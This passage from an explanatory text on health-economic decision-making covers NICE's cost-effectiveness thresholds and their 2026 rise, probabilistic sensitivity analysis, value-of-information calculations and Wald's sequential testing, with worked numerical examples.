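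When the range includes the threshold and a doctor must decide without a test whether to treat, Dominitz and Manski show that the minimax-regret rule is to treat if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. For a range from 1% to 30%, the midpoint is 15.5%, so the doctor in the example should treat. The rule works because regret grows in proportion to the distance between the true probability and the threshold.

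Casali and colleagues also suggest a probabilistic sensitivity analysis that counts how often each treatment comes out best. The count shows how stable the choice is, but it can be misleading, because a treatment that is slightly better in 70% of runs and much worse in the rest may be the wrong choice.

Errors in the probability and the utility can also combine. In Dominitz and Manski's model, the doctor should treat if the probability of illness plus the utility of treatment is more than 1. With estimates of 0.15 and 0.90, treatment is still right if one of them is 0.03 too high, but wrong if both are. Even then the loss would be only 0.01, because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold. Doctors therefore most need better estimates when the sum could plausibly be far above or far below 1.

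## Cost-effectiveness decisions in health systems

A health service with a fixed budget has to consider cost in a way that a doctor treating one patient often doesn't, because money it spends on a new drug is no longer available for other patients' operations, scans and nurses. In England, NICE committees therefore weigh the health a new treatment adds against its extra cost.

This choice has the same parts as the test-and-treat example. The actions are the treatments the service could fund, including the care it already provides. A state of the world is one complete set of values for a model's unknown inputs, such as how long a drug delays relapse or how much a hospital stay costs. The utility is called net monetary benefit.

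### Net monetary benefit

Compared with current care, the net monetary benefit of a treatment is

λ × (QALYs gained) − (extra cost),

where λ is the cost-effectiveness threshold, the most that the service will pay for one QALY. Suppose a treatment adds 0.5 QALYs per patient and costs £14,000 more than current care. NICE used thresholds from £20,000 to £30,000 until spring 2026, and has used £25,000 to £35,000 since then:

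| Threshold | Range | Value of 0.5 QALYs | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | Old, lower end | £10,000 | −£4,000 |
| £30,000 | Old, upper end | £15,000 | £1,000 |
| £25,000 | New, lower end | £12,500 | −£1,500 |
| £35,000 | New, upper end | £17,500 | £3,500 |

The treatment is worth funding at the upper end of either range but not at the lower end. Under the old range, a committee had to use a threshold near the top to accept it, whereas any threshold above £28,000 is enough under the new one.

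That £28,000 is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), the extra cost divided by the QALYs gained. Committees usually discuss this ratio, but it can mislead. A treatment that saves £14,000 and loses 0.5 QALYs also has a ratio of £28,000. At a threshold of £30,000, its net monetary benefit is −£1,000, so the service should reject it, although it should accept the treatment in the table. Averaging over many possible states makes this problem worse. Pieters, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis*, point out that an average ratio is interpretable only when there are two options and every difference in cost and health is positive. Net benefit doesn't require these conditions, and the best option is the one with the highest net benefit.

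Dividing net monetary benefit by the threshold gives net health benefit, measured in QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, £14,000 could buy 0.56 QALYs elsewhere, so a treatment that costs £14,000 and adds 0.5 QALYs has a net health benefit of −0.06 QALYs. This result depends on the assumption that the health service could gain a QALY elsewhere for £25,000.

### Probabilistic sensitivity analysis

Nobody knows the inputs of such a model exactly. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis turns the uncertainty about them into uncertainty about net benefit:

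1. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, based on trials, records or expert judgement. If two inputs tend to be high or low together, the distributions should reflect this.
2. A computer reruns the model with values drawn from these distributions, often thousands of times, until further runs barely change the results. Each run gives the treatments' net benefits in one possible state.
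3. The average over all the runs estimates each treatment's expected net benefit. The share of runs in which a treatment comes out best estimates the probability that it is cost-effective.

Running the model once with every input at its average value is quicker but gives the wrong answer if the results aren't linear in the inputs. Suppose a treatment costs £12,000 more than current care and its benefit is worth £2,000 for each year before a relapse. The yearly risk of relapse is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, which gives an average time to relapse of about 10 years or 3.3 years respectively. With the average risk of 20%, the model gives 5 years and a net benefit of −£2,000. But the expected time to relapse is the average of 10 and 3.3 years, or about 6.7 years, so the expected net benefit is about £1,300.

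Pieters and colleagues found an error of this kind in a model of typhoid vaccination in Uganda. They asked how high a typhoid patient's probability of needing hospital care must be to justify vaccinating babies at nine months, with a catch-up campaign for children up to five. With the other inputs fixed at their averages, this programme was never the best choice. When they allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, it became cost-effective at a probability of about 6%.

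### Why the average should decide

In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, argued that a health service should fund the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. He opposed borrowing a threshold such as 95% from significance tests and applying it to the calculated probability that a treatment is cost-effective.

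The reason is that the service can't avoid choosing. If it refuses a new treatment for lack of evidence, patients get current care, which may be worse value. Favoring current care whenever there is doubt therefore leads to lost health. In Claxton's view, the spread of possible net benefits matters only for a separate decision, whether to collect more evidence.

Suppose a treatment has a 40% chance of gaining £10,000 per patient in net benefit and a 60% chance of losing £2,000. The expected gain is

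0.4 × £10,000 − 0.6 × £2,000 = £2,800.

The treatment is probably not cost-effective, but the service should fund it because the possible gain, though less likely, is five times the possible loss. At £25,000 per QALY, a service that refused it to 10,000 patients would give up an expected 1,120 QALYs.

*Decision curve analysis*, a 2023 paper on the net benefit of prediction models, reaches the same conclusion. It warns that requiring statistical significance could mean studying millions of patients and would delay the use of models that are probably better.

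Claxton's argument needs defensible probabilities. In the example, the expected gain is positive if the chance of the good outcome is above one in six. If the evidence supported only a range from 10% to 40%, expected net benefit would not determine the choice. Minimax regret would still favour funding if the service had to treat everyone alike, because the largest regret is £2,000 from funding and £10,000 from refusing. But neither argument helps if a company's model exaggerates the benefit in every run.

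### Aversion to risk

Maximising expected net benefit treats a gain of £10,000 as offsetting a loss of £10,000. People are often more cautious than this, but uncertainty about a treatment's average effect matters less to an individual than it may seem. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (2025) gives an example in which the estimated cure rate is 65% for a new treatment and 55% for standard care, each with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the two estimates are independent, there is about a 28% chance that standard care is better. But even a very cautious patient who wants only to be cured should choose the new treatment, because their own chance of being cured is 65% with it and 55% with standard care.

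The health service has more reason to worry, because the state is the same for all its patients. If the treatment in a case like Claxton's is bad value, it is bad value for all 10,000 of them, and the service loses £20 million. The usual reply is that a health service makes many such decisions, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If it funded 20 independent treatments of equal size with these odds, it would have only about a 1.6% chance of an overall loss.

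This reply works for most drugs, but it assumes that the errors in different decisions are independent. If companies use the same optimistic method to predict survival in all 20 models, the errors will not cancel out. Other decisions also can't offset the risk from a treatment that takes up a large share of the budget. Even in these cases, the service can include its caution in the utility instead of requiring statistical significance. In the example, refusing would be right only if the service gave each pound of loss more than 3.33 times the weight of a pound of gain.

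### Costs and approvals that cannot be reversed

Claxton's rule is less reliable when a decision today limits what the service can do tomorrow. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year will need the same treatment for ten years, and that a trial will show after one year whether it gains £10,000 or loses £2,000 per patient. For simplicity, the trial is free and later years count as much as earlier ones. The service can approve the treatment now or wait for the result:

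| Circumstances | Approve now | Wait for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The service can withdraw approval freely | £38.8 million | £36.0 million |
| Starting costs £6 million that it can't recover | £32.8 million | £33.6 million |
| It can't withdraw approval, or approval stops the trial | £28.0 million | £36.0 million |

Waiting gives up an expected £2.8 million in the first year. After that, the service funds the treatment only if it works, for an expected value of 0.4 × £10 million × 9 = £36 million. If the service can withdraw approval freely, it gets both benefits by approving now. If it can't, approving now gives an expected £2.8 million a year for ten years. Waiting is better when irrecoverable starting costs exceed about £4.7 million, because a service that waits has only a 40% chance of paying them.

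This qualifies Claxton's rule without bringing back significance tests. "Approve now and withdraw if the trial goes badly" and "wait" are whole plans, and Savage counted a whole plan as a single action. The service should still choose the plan with the highest expected net benefit, rather than compare only the immediate options.

In *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) drew up a seven-point checklist for deciding whether NICE should approve a treatment outright, approve it while research continues, allow it only in research, or reject it. They concluded that expected cost-effectiveness is necessary for approval but not sufficient. They also doubted that NICE could realistically withdraw a treatment only because the promised research had not been done, since threatening to do so would be neither ethical nor credible.

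Irreversibility also affects the price that a company can charge. In the example, the price could rise by £2,800 per patient and the treatment would still be just cost-effective on average. But if approval is permanent, the company would have to cut the price by £1,250 to make approving now as good as waiting. Claxton and colleagues argue that a predictable policy of this kind would let companies choose between lowering the price, accepting limited use and doing the research earlier.

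Irrecoverable costs can include more than buildings and machines. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (2024) includes the effort of changing clinical guidelines and moving patients to another treatment. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* (2018) examines a repair for complex aneurysms of the main artery in the abdomen. Hospitals already had most of the equipment, but surgical teams would need continuing training and the operation was irreversible. There were no randomised trials, and the study favoured using the operation only in research.

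### How the threshold changed

The analysis so far takes the threshold as given. NICE's old range came from the judgement of its early advisers rather than from measurements of what the NHS could achieve with the money, and it stayed the same for over two decades.

On 1 December 2025, the government announced that the range would rise as part of a trade agreement that removed US tariffs on British medicines. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, the drug companies' trade association, the ABPI, had earlier called for the threshold to double, and some companies had threatened to withdraw investment from Britain. NICE (2025) said the change was meant to improve conditions for drug companies in the UK. It expected to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, on top of the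 70 or so it already recommends.

Ministers, not NICE, made the decision, and they first needed a new legal power to impose it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses to a consultation on that power. Of these, 76% opposed letting NICE skip consultation on changes that ministers had ordered, and many respondents feared political interference. The government went ahead, arguing that the threshold is a matter of public policy because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, and that NICE should stay independent in its other methods.

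NICE's chair made a similar case in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*, writing that it is right for government to determine health spending in a tax-funded service. The Office of Health Economics broadly agreed in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, saying that elected ministers should arguably set the threshold, which could also serve aims such as attracting investment. But it asked whether any evidence supported the figures of £25,000 and £35,000.

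### What the money could do elsewhere

The strongest evidence against the new range is that the NHS seems able to produce health much more cheaply. A study led by Claxton estimated that, at the margin, the NHS spends about £13,000 to produce one more QALY. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* gives a University of York estimate of £5,000 to £15,000. Researchers base these figures on how deaths vary with health spending and must then estimate the effect on quality of life, so any single figure is uncertain. But even the highest is below £20,000, the bottom of NICE's old range.

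At £13,000 per QALY, the £14,000 for the treatment in the first table would produce about 1.08 QALYs elsewhere, so funding it would add 0.5 QALYs for some patients and take about 1.08 from others. At a threshold of £35,000, the same treatment has a net health benefit of +0.1 QALYs. The threshold must match what the NHS gives up for a positive figure to mean that total health rises, which is how NICE's committees interpret it.

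*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that drugs funded between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs. It also cites a projection that spending an extra £1 billion a year on medicines would displace care worth nearly 120,000 QALYs and lead to about 4,500 more deaths a year. That projection implies that the displaced care costs about £8,300 per QALY; at £13,000 per QALY, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs. Neither loss figure subtracts the health gained from the new medicines, which at £30,000 per QALY would be only about 33,000 QALYs.

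Some of the money may buy no extra health. A drug that adds 0.5 QALYs could cost up to £15,000 more than current care at the top of the old range, and can cost up to £17,500 more at the top of the new one. A company that would have accepted the old maximum can now ask for £2,500 more for the same drug.

The total cost is disputed. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, suggested it would be about £1 billion. The official budget forecast included a £3.3 billion rise in spending on branded medicines by 2028/29. Claxton put the eventual yearly cost of the higher threshold alone at about £5 billion. These figures cover different periods and policies, so they aren't directly comparable.

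Supporters of the rise have two main replies. The first is that prices have gone up since NICE originally chose its range. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues answer that the threshold should measure what the NHS can produce, so adjusting it for inflation makes sense only if the original figure measured that. The second is that the money will come from growth in the health budget instead of cuts. Ed Wilson, a health economist at the University of Exeter, points out that the NHS could have spent that money on shorter waiting lists or medication reviews, which probably cost less per QALY.

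Ministers are entitled to accept some loss of health in return for exports and investment. But their decision would be clearer if they stated that loss and weighed it against the economic gain, instead of combining both in a threshold that is supposed to measure health alone.

### How committees deal with uncertainty

NICE's manual for these appraisals (2022, last updated March 2026) partly follows Claxton. A committee's preferred estimate should normally be an average from a probabilistic analysis, and no significance test is required. Analysts must also report the probability that the treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, and committees must consider the likelihood and consequences of a wrong decision.

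There is no fixed cut-off. If the most plausible ICER is below £25,000, a committee normally bases its decision on the estimate and on whether the treatment is an acceptable use of NHS resources. Above £25,000, it must also discuss how certain the estimate is, benefits that QALYs don't capture, and health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for the treatment must be stronger still.

In practice, committees accept a lower maximum cost per QALY when the evidence is weak. A committee might accept up to £30,000 with good evidence but only £25,000 with weak evidence, so it would approve a treatment costing £28,000 per QALY in the first case and refuse it in the second. This caution is reasonable if it allows for irreversible costs or a biased model. But if the only uncertainty is in inputs that the probabilistic analysis already varies, the average result already reflects it, and the committee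 would be counting it twice.

Committees should also want more certainty when a treatment would have a large effect on NHS resources. They may accept less for rare diseases, children and complex new technologies, where good evidence is hard to get. For a promising medicine with too little evidence, they can recommend managed access. The NHS then pays for it from a separate fund, at a temporary price, while researchers collect data for up to five years. If the committee later refuses the medicine, new patients can't have it. Withdrawing the medicine should be easier than reversing a normal approval because the agreement allows for it from the start.

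Early evidence on the new range is thin. Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, compared 12 positive recommendations since April 2026 with 13 from the same season a year earlier:

| Position relative to the range | Old range | New range |
|---|---|---|
| Below | 1 | 1 |
| Lower end | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 6 | 5 |
| Upper end | 2 | 3 |
| Above | 0 | 1 |

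The three consultants concluded that committees are using the whole of the new range. The counts are consistent with this, but they are much too small to show that committees have become more generous within it. The comparison also leaves out refusals, such as the September 2026 draft guidance rejecting lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV. Bone (2026), in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*, reports that NICE accepted that the drug reduces the risk of infection more than daily pills do, but did not find it cost-effective.

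The ABPI estimated in November that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher NICE threshold range (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Even if accurate, that estimate can't show whether the change improves health overall, because it leaves out the patients who lose other care.

### Objections to choosing by QALYs

Many people think a QALY for someone who is very ill should count for more than one for someone who is nearly well. NICE now gives extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with severe conditions, measuring severity by how much future health they lose under current care. The weight is 1.2 if they lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of their expected total, and 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%. With a weight of 1.2, the treatment that adds 0.5 QALYs counts as adding 0.6, and its net monetary benefit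 at £25,000 per QALY rises from −£1,500 to £1,000.

The drug industry considers these weights too restrictive. ABPI's *Government must free NICE to unlock access to medicines for severe conditions* complains that some patients miss out on medicines the previous system would have approved. NICE kept its method but promised research into what the public wants. An opposite objection is that the calculation gives no extra weight to patients who lose care elsewhere, although some of them may be just as ill. NICE partly addresses this by requiring analysts to also show the net health benefit without the weights.

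The same problem is larger for very rare diseases, where the NICE threshold runs from £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY because companies find it hard to develop and test drugs for so few patients. At £13,000 per QALY, the NHS could use £300,000 to produce about 23 QALYs for other people. Someone may still defend the higher threshold, but only on grounds of fairness, since total health would fall.

QALYs can also seem to discriminate against disabled people. Ten more years of life count as ten QALYs for someone in full health, but only six for someone whose lasting disability gives their health a value of 0.6. NICE does not let committees single out a subgroup of patients solely because of its members' health values, so they can't refuse a drug only to disabled patients. That rule gives no protection when a disease disables everyone who has it. A committee could count each added year equally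 for everyone, but it would then give no credit to a treatment that improved quality of life without extending it.

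## The value of collecting more information

The value of information is the reduction in expected loss when a decision maker can see data before choosing. Claxton separated the decision to fund a treatment from the decision to pay for more evidence about it. The second decision depends on how much that evidence could improve the health service's choice.

In the test-and-treat example with a 10% prior, a doctor without a test does best by never treating, which has an expected loss of 1.00. Following the test reduces this to 0.46, so the test is worth 0.54. With perfect knowledge, the doctor would treat every ill patient and no healthy ones, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0.8, and no real test could be worth more to this doctor.

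### Why free information never has a negative value

Let a\* be the best action without the data, and let L(a | x) be the expected loss of action a after result x. Then

Σₓ P(x) × minₐ L(a | x) ≤ Σₓ P(x) × L(a\* | x) = L(a\*).

The left side is the expected loss of someone who waits for the data, and the right side is the expected loss of someone who acts now. The inequality holds because a\* is still available after every result, so the best action then can't be worse than a\*. If a\* remains a best choice whatever the result, the two sides are equal and the data have no value for the decision.

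The proof that more information cannot increase expected loss assumes that the data are free and that the decision maker minimises expected loss under a single prior. Someone who uses a set of priors may prefer not to see the data, as in the Ellsberg urn problem. The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible results, so a particular result can still lead to a worse decision, as when a false positive leads a doctor to treat a healthy patient.

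The value changes with the prior:

| Prior probability of illness | Best action without the test | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do not treat | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10% | Do not treat | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 1/9 | Either | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 30% | Treat | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 50% | Treat | 0.50 | 0 |

The test is worth most when the probability of illness is at the treatment threshold of 1/9, where the doctor has no reason to prefer either action. At a probability of 50%, the doctor is least sure whether the patient is ill, but the test is worth nothing because treating is at least as good as not treating even after a negative result.

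These values are also reliable only if the prior is reasonable. A doctor who wrongly puts the probability of illness at 1% will calculate that the test is worthless, so overconfident people can undervalue the information that could correct them.

### Perfect information as a ceiling

Health economists usually work with net benefit, so they look for a rise in net benefit instead of a fall in loss. If NB(d, θ) is the net benefit of option d when the model's inputs have the values θ, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

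EVPI = E[max_d NB(d, θ)] − max_d E[NB(d, θ)].

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning θ, and the second is the result of choosing now.

The treatment described earlier has a 40% chance of gaining £10,000 per patient and a 60% chance of losing £2,000, so funding it now has an expected net benefit of £2,800 per patient. With perfect information, the service would fund it only if it worked, for an expected net benefit of 0.4 × £10,000 = £4,000. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, £1,200 per patient. If the decision affects 5,000 patients, no study of this treatment can be worth more than £6 million.

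The number of patients is uncertain, because a better treatment may arrive or the price may fall. Analysts have used horizons of 5 to 15 years, according to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, and they discount later years. If the 5,000 patients arrive evenly over ten years, discounting at 3.5% a year reduces the ceiling to about £5.2 million.

A study usually informs only some of the inputs. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning those inputs, called φ here, while the rest stay uncertain:

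EVPPI = E_φ[max_d E(NB(d, θ) | φ)] − max_d E[NB(d, θ)].

Suppose the treatment either adds health worth £12,000 or adds none, and its cost is equally likely to be £1,000 or £3,000. The average cost is £2,000, so the expected net benefit is still £2,800. The service would refuse a treatment that didn't work, so learning the health effect is worth £1,200. Learning the cost is worth nothing, because the expected net benefit is positive at either cost.

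### What a particular study is worth

Real studies can mislead, so they are worth less than perfect information. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) for a study that will produce data X is

EVSI = E_X[max_d E(NB(d, θ) | X)] − max_d E[NB(d, θ)].

Suppose a trial would give the right result 90% of the time, whether or not the treatment works. The service would fund the treatment after a favourable result, which contributes 0.36 × £10,000 − 0.06 × £2,000 = £3,480 to the expected net benefit, and refuse it after an unfavourable result, which contributes £0. The EVSI is £3,480 − £2,800 = £680 per patient, or £3.4 million for 5,000 patients. A trial that was right only 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because funding the treatment would still have a positive expected net benefit after an unfavourable result. In this example, a trial has to be right more than about 77% of the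 time to have any value.

The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) subtracts the cost:

ENBS = (patients affected) × EVSI − (cost of the study).

If the trial costs £1 million, its ENBS is £2.4 million. The cost should also include any benefit patients lose while they wait. If the service withholds the treatment from another 1,000 patients during the trial, it gives up an expected £2.8 million, and the ENBS falls to −£0.4 million. The trial is then worth running only if the service can fund the treatment in the meantime and withdraw it later.

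For many cancer drugs, a decision-maker can wait for more trial data. Of NICE's 229 appraisals of new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022, 158 relied on trials in which fewer than half the patients had died. The company has often already committed to finishing such a trial, so the main drawback of waiting may be the delay.

Information can also have value when the task is only to estimate a quantity. Under squared loss, the value of a study is the expected reduction in variance. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a model of how many strokes a city would avoid by halving air pollution from traffic.

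### Estimating the values by simulation

Calculating the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) takes almost no extra work once an analyst has run a probabilistic sensitivity analysis. The analyst takes the highest net benefit among the options in each run, averages these values over all the runs, and subtracts the average net benefit of the option with the highest average.

The EVPPI is harder to compute because it needs an average within an average. The direct method fixes the inputs of interest at one set of values, runs the model many times while the other inputs vary, and then repeats the process for the next set. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2016), in *Estimating the expected value of partial perfect information in health economic evaluations*, cite advice to use about 10,000 draws at each level, which makes 100 million runs. At a hundredth of a second per run, one group of inputs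 would take over 11 days.

With regression, the analyst doesn't need the inner set of runs. The analyst plots the net benefit from each original run against the input of interest. Runs with nearly the same value of that input have different net benefits because the other inputs vary. A smooth curve through the points averages out this variation, so its height estimates the expected net benefit at each value of the input. The analyst can then calculate the EVPPI from the curve.

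The same idea works for the EVSI:

1. Take the inputs from one run of the sensitivity analysis.
2. Simulate the data that the proposed study might produce if those inputs were true, including patients who drop out or are still alive at the end.
3. Reduce the simulated data to a short summary, such as the number of deaths and the total follow-up time.
4. Repeat this for every run, then fit a regression of the difference in net benefit between the new treatment and current care on the summary. The fitted value estimates what someone who saw those data would expect the difference to be.
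5. For each run, take the fitted value if it is positive and zero otherwise, and average the results. Subtract the overall average difference, or zero if that average is negative.

Simple regression methods work well for up to about four inputs. A more flexible method can handle more inputs, but its main calculation takes about eight times as long when the number of runs doubles. Heath and her co-authors sped up this calculation by treating each run as a measurement at one location and using techniques for drawing maps from scattered measurements.

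Simulated studies are often tidier than real ones. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) adds realistic gaps to the simulated data. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (Benetti, 2026) simulates studies in which doctors choose treatments instead of assigning them at random. It estimates how large such a study must be to match the value of an ideal randomised trial. The required size depends on what the analyst assumes about the bias, because a larger sample does not remove bias by itself.

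### Choosing the size of a study

Each extra patient in a trial usually adds less information than the one before, while the cost per patient stays roughly constant. The best sample size maximizes the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). Beyond that size, another patient would cost more than the information is worth. Unlike the regret-based sample sizes described earlier, this sample size depends on how many later patients will benefit.

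Bader, Cossin and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, use the example of a trial of telemedicine for nursing home residents with chronic wounds. Enrolling two more people, one in each group, costs about €4,500. With 100 participants, the next pair would reduce the expected loss from a wrong decision by about €481,000. With 300, the reduction would be only €7,200, and at 328 it falls just below the cost. A standard power calculation gives a similar sample size, 306, but the two results would differ more if the illness were much rarer, because the power calculation does not account for the number of future patients. The method also assumes that telemedicine is better by €968 per patient, whereas a full calculation of the expected value of sample information (EVSI) would average over the possible differences.

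*The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* shows that a trial's exact size may matter far less than what it measures. The paper considers a further trial of penicillin allergy testing, to follow one called ALABAMA. The best size was 840 participants, with a cost of £1.85 million and an expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) of £241.7 million. Enrolling 1,267, enough for 90% power when added to the original trial, would cost £2.37 million and have an ENBS of £241.5 million. But if the larger trial collected only clinical outcomes, without data on costs and quality of life, its ENBS would fall to £17.2 million.

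### The Navy's wasted shells

A study's size need not be fixed in advance. In early 1943, the US Navy was comparing ways of firing shells. According to an account quoted in Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the standard method was to fire two designs in pairs, perhaps 1,000 times, and prefer one if it won more than 53% of the rounds. Captain Garret Schuyler complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that the tests were too long, and that an experienced officer could often see much earlier that one design was better.

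Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman suspected that a test with a flexible length could be more efficient, but they couldn't work out the mathematics, so they took the idea to Wald. Wald was unenthusiastic at first, according to Wallis's recollection, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020). A day later he thought the idea was logical but would probably lead to weaker tests. The next day he phoned to say that such tests existed and were more powerful, and that he knew how to make them.

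*Sequential Analysis* recounts a precursor to Wald's test. In 1929, Dodge and Romig designed inspections that took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. Wald devised his test, which allowed a decision after every observation, in April 1943. Military secrecy delayed its publication until Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester calculates after each observation how many times as probable the data are under one hypothesis as under the other. The tester accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio is high enough, accepts the second if it is low enough, and otherwise collects another observation. For error rates of 5%, the limits are about 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19. Because the tester accepts the first hypothesis only when the data are at least 19 times as probable under it, the chance of accepting it when the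 second is true is at most 1/19 of the chance of accepting it when the first is true.

Suppose the better shell design wins 60% of rounds. Each win for design A multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each loss divides it by 1.5. A lead of seven wins gives a ratio of about 17, and a lead of eight gives about 26, so the Navy should stop when either design is eight wins ahead. It would then pick the worse design about 4% of the time, after 37 rounds on average. A test of fixed length would need nearly 80 rounds to be as reliable. If the designs are equally good, the sequential test takes 64 rounds on average, though some tests will take far longer.

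Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

### Stopping rules from losses and costs

Wald's test takes the error rates as given, so it cannot be used to decide whether 5% is low enough or whether another shell is worth firing. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, started from the loss of each wrong action and the cost of each observation. At every stage, the decision maker either stops and acts or takes another observation.

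Suppose the doctor can repeat the test, each test has a loss of c, and its errors are independent. If q is the current probability of illness and J(q) is the lowest achievable expected loss from that point on, then

J(q) = min{10q, 1 + q, c + E[J(q′)]},

where q′ is the probability after the next result. The three terms are the expected losses of not treating, treating and testing again.

We can solve this by working backwards. Let c be 0.1, and allow at most two tests. After one positive result, q is 1/3. Treating has an expected loss of 1.33, while a second test has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.2 + 2.6/3 = 1.17, so the doctor should test again. After one negative result, q is 1.4% and not treating has an expected loss of 0.14, so another test, which alone has a loss of 0.1, isn't worthwhile. With a 10% prior, the plans compare as follows:

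| Plan | Expected loss, including tests |
|---|---|
| No test, never treat | 1.00 |
| Always test once | 0.56 |
| Always test twice | 0.59 |
| Test again only after a positive result | 0.52 |

The last two plans lead to the same treatment decisions, because the doctor treats only after two positive results. The last plan is better because 73% of patients avoid the second test.

Without a limit on the number of tests, a doctor who looks only one test ahead can stop too soon. After two positive results, q is about 69%. One negative result would lower it only to 22%, still above the treatment threshold of 1/9, so one more test has no value by itself. But two negative results would lower q to 3%, and the doctor would no longer treat. The equation accounts for this because J(q′) includes the option of further tests.

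In the solution, the doctor stops without treating if q is below a lower cut-off, treats if it is above an upper one, and tests in between. This is again a sequential probability ratio test, because the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by Wald's ratio. But the limits now come from the prior, the losses and the cost of testing, so raising the cost of a test narrows the range of q in which the doctor keeps testing.

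A clinical trial can use the same reasoning. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the value of information as the key link between decision theory and trial design. It defines the EVSI of enrolling the next group of patients as the expected gain from deciding after their results instead of now. Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*, used data from three British trials to simulate a design that stops when further recruitment would cost more than it is worth:

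| Trial | Original pairs of patients | Average pairs, value-based stopping | Change in expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery or a sling for shoulder fractures | 125 | 73 | +0.3% |
| Computer-based speech therapy after a stroke | 95 | 166 | +6.7% |
| Hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand | 124 | 174 | +0.2% |

Value-based stopping would have made two of the three trials longer. The gains for the shoulder and hand trials are so small that the cost of extra interim analyses, which the simulations left out, might cancel them. The method also requires results to arrive during recruitment. If recruitment takes six months and patients need a year of follow-up, no results are available before the last patient joins.

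### A cancer research group tries it

SWOG, a US network that runs publicly funded cancer trials, tested value-of-information estimates on real proposals in 2015 and 2016. Its executive committee scored nine proposals from 1 (best) to 5, saw the estimates, and then scored the proposals again (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018, *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*). The estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.4 billion.

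The negative values arose mainly from expensive drugs whose expected benefits, at $150,000 per QALY, were worth less than their expected costs. A decision maker who maximised net benefit could decline to use such a drug even after a successful trial, so the proof that free information can't hurt still holds for them. The estimates make more sense as forecasts of what would happen if doctors adopted whatever worked.

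The committee changed its scores for eight of the nine proposals but did not change any decision to approve or reject. The proposal with the highest estimate, a trial for cancers of unknown origin, scored 4.00 before and after. The proposal with the lowest estimate, a colorectal cancer trial, went from 3.00 to 4.00. The two ended with the same score even though their estimates differed by more than $18 billion. The committee had other things to consider, including scientific merit and feasibility, but the difference seems to have had little influence.

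### Why funders seldom use the estimates

An earlier British pilot had a similar result. Committees found the analyses interesting and potentially useful, but their decisions did not change. Minelli and Baio (2015) wrote in *Value of Information* that funders mostly set priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties. According to *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, researchers who do calculate the value of a trial usually do so in addition to a conventional sample size calculation, not in place of one.

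Slow computation used to be a barrier to estimating the value of more information, but regression has largely removed it. Carlson and his co-authors think the remaining barriers are more cultural than technical. Some SWOG researchers felt they were penalized for drug prices they could not control, and others thought the estimates put rare cancers at a disadvantage. The team added estimates that left out treatment costs and estimates per patient. These addressed the complaints but were less useful for dividing a fixed budget, which depends on costs and patient numbers.

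There are also technical reasons for caution. SWOG's clinicians found it difficult to say how uncertain they were about a treatment, and the whole calculation depends on that uncertainty. British committees questioned the quality and relevance of the models. Changing the time horizon alone can triple an estimate. With 500 patients a year and no discounting, the £1,200 per patient in the earlier example comes to £3 million over 5 years and £9 million over 15. A model that leaves out an important uncertainty also can't be used to value research that would resolve it.

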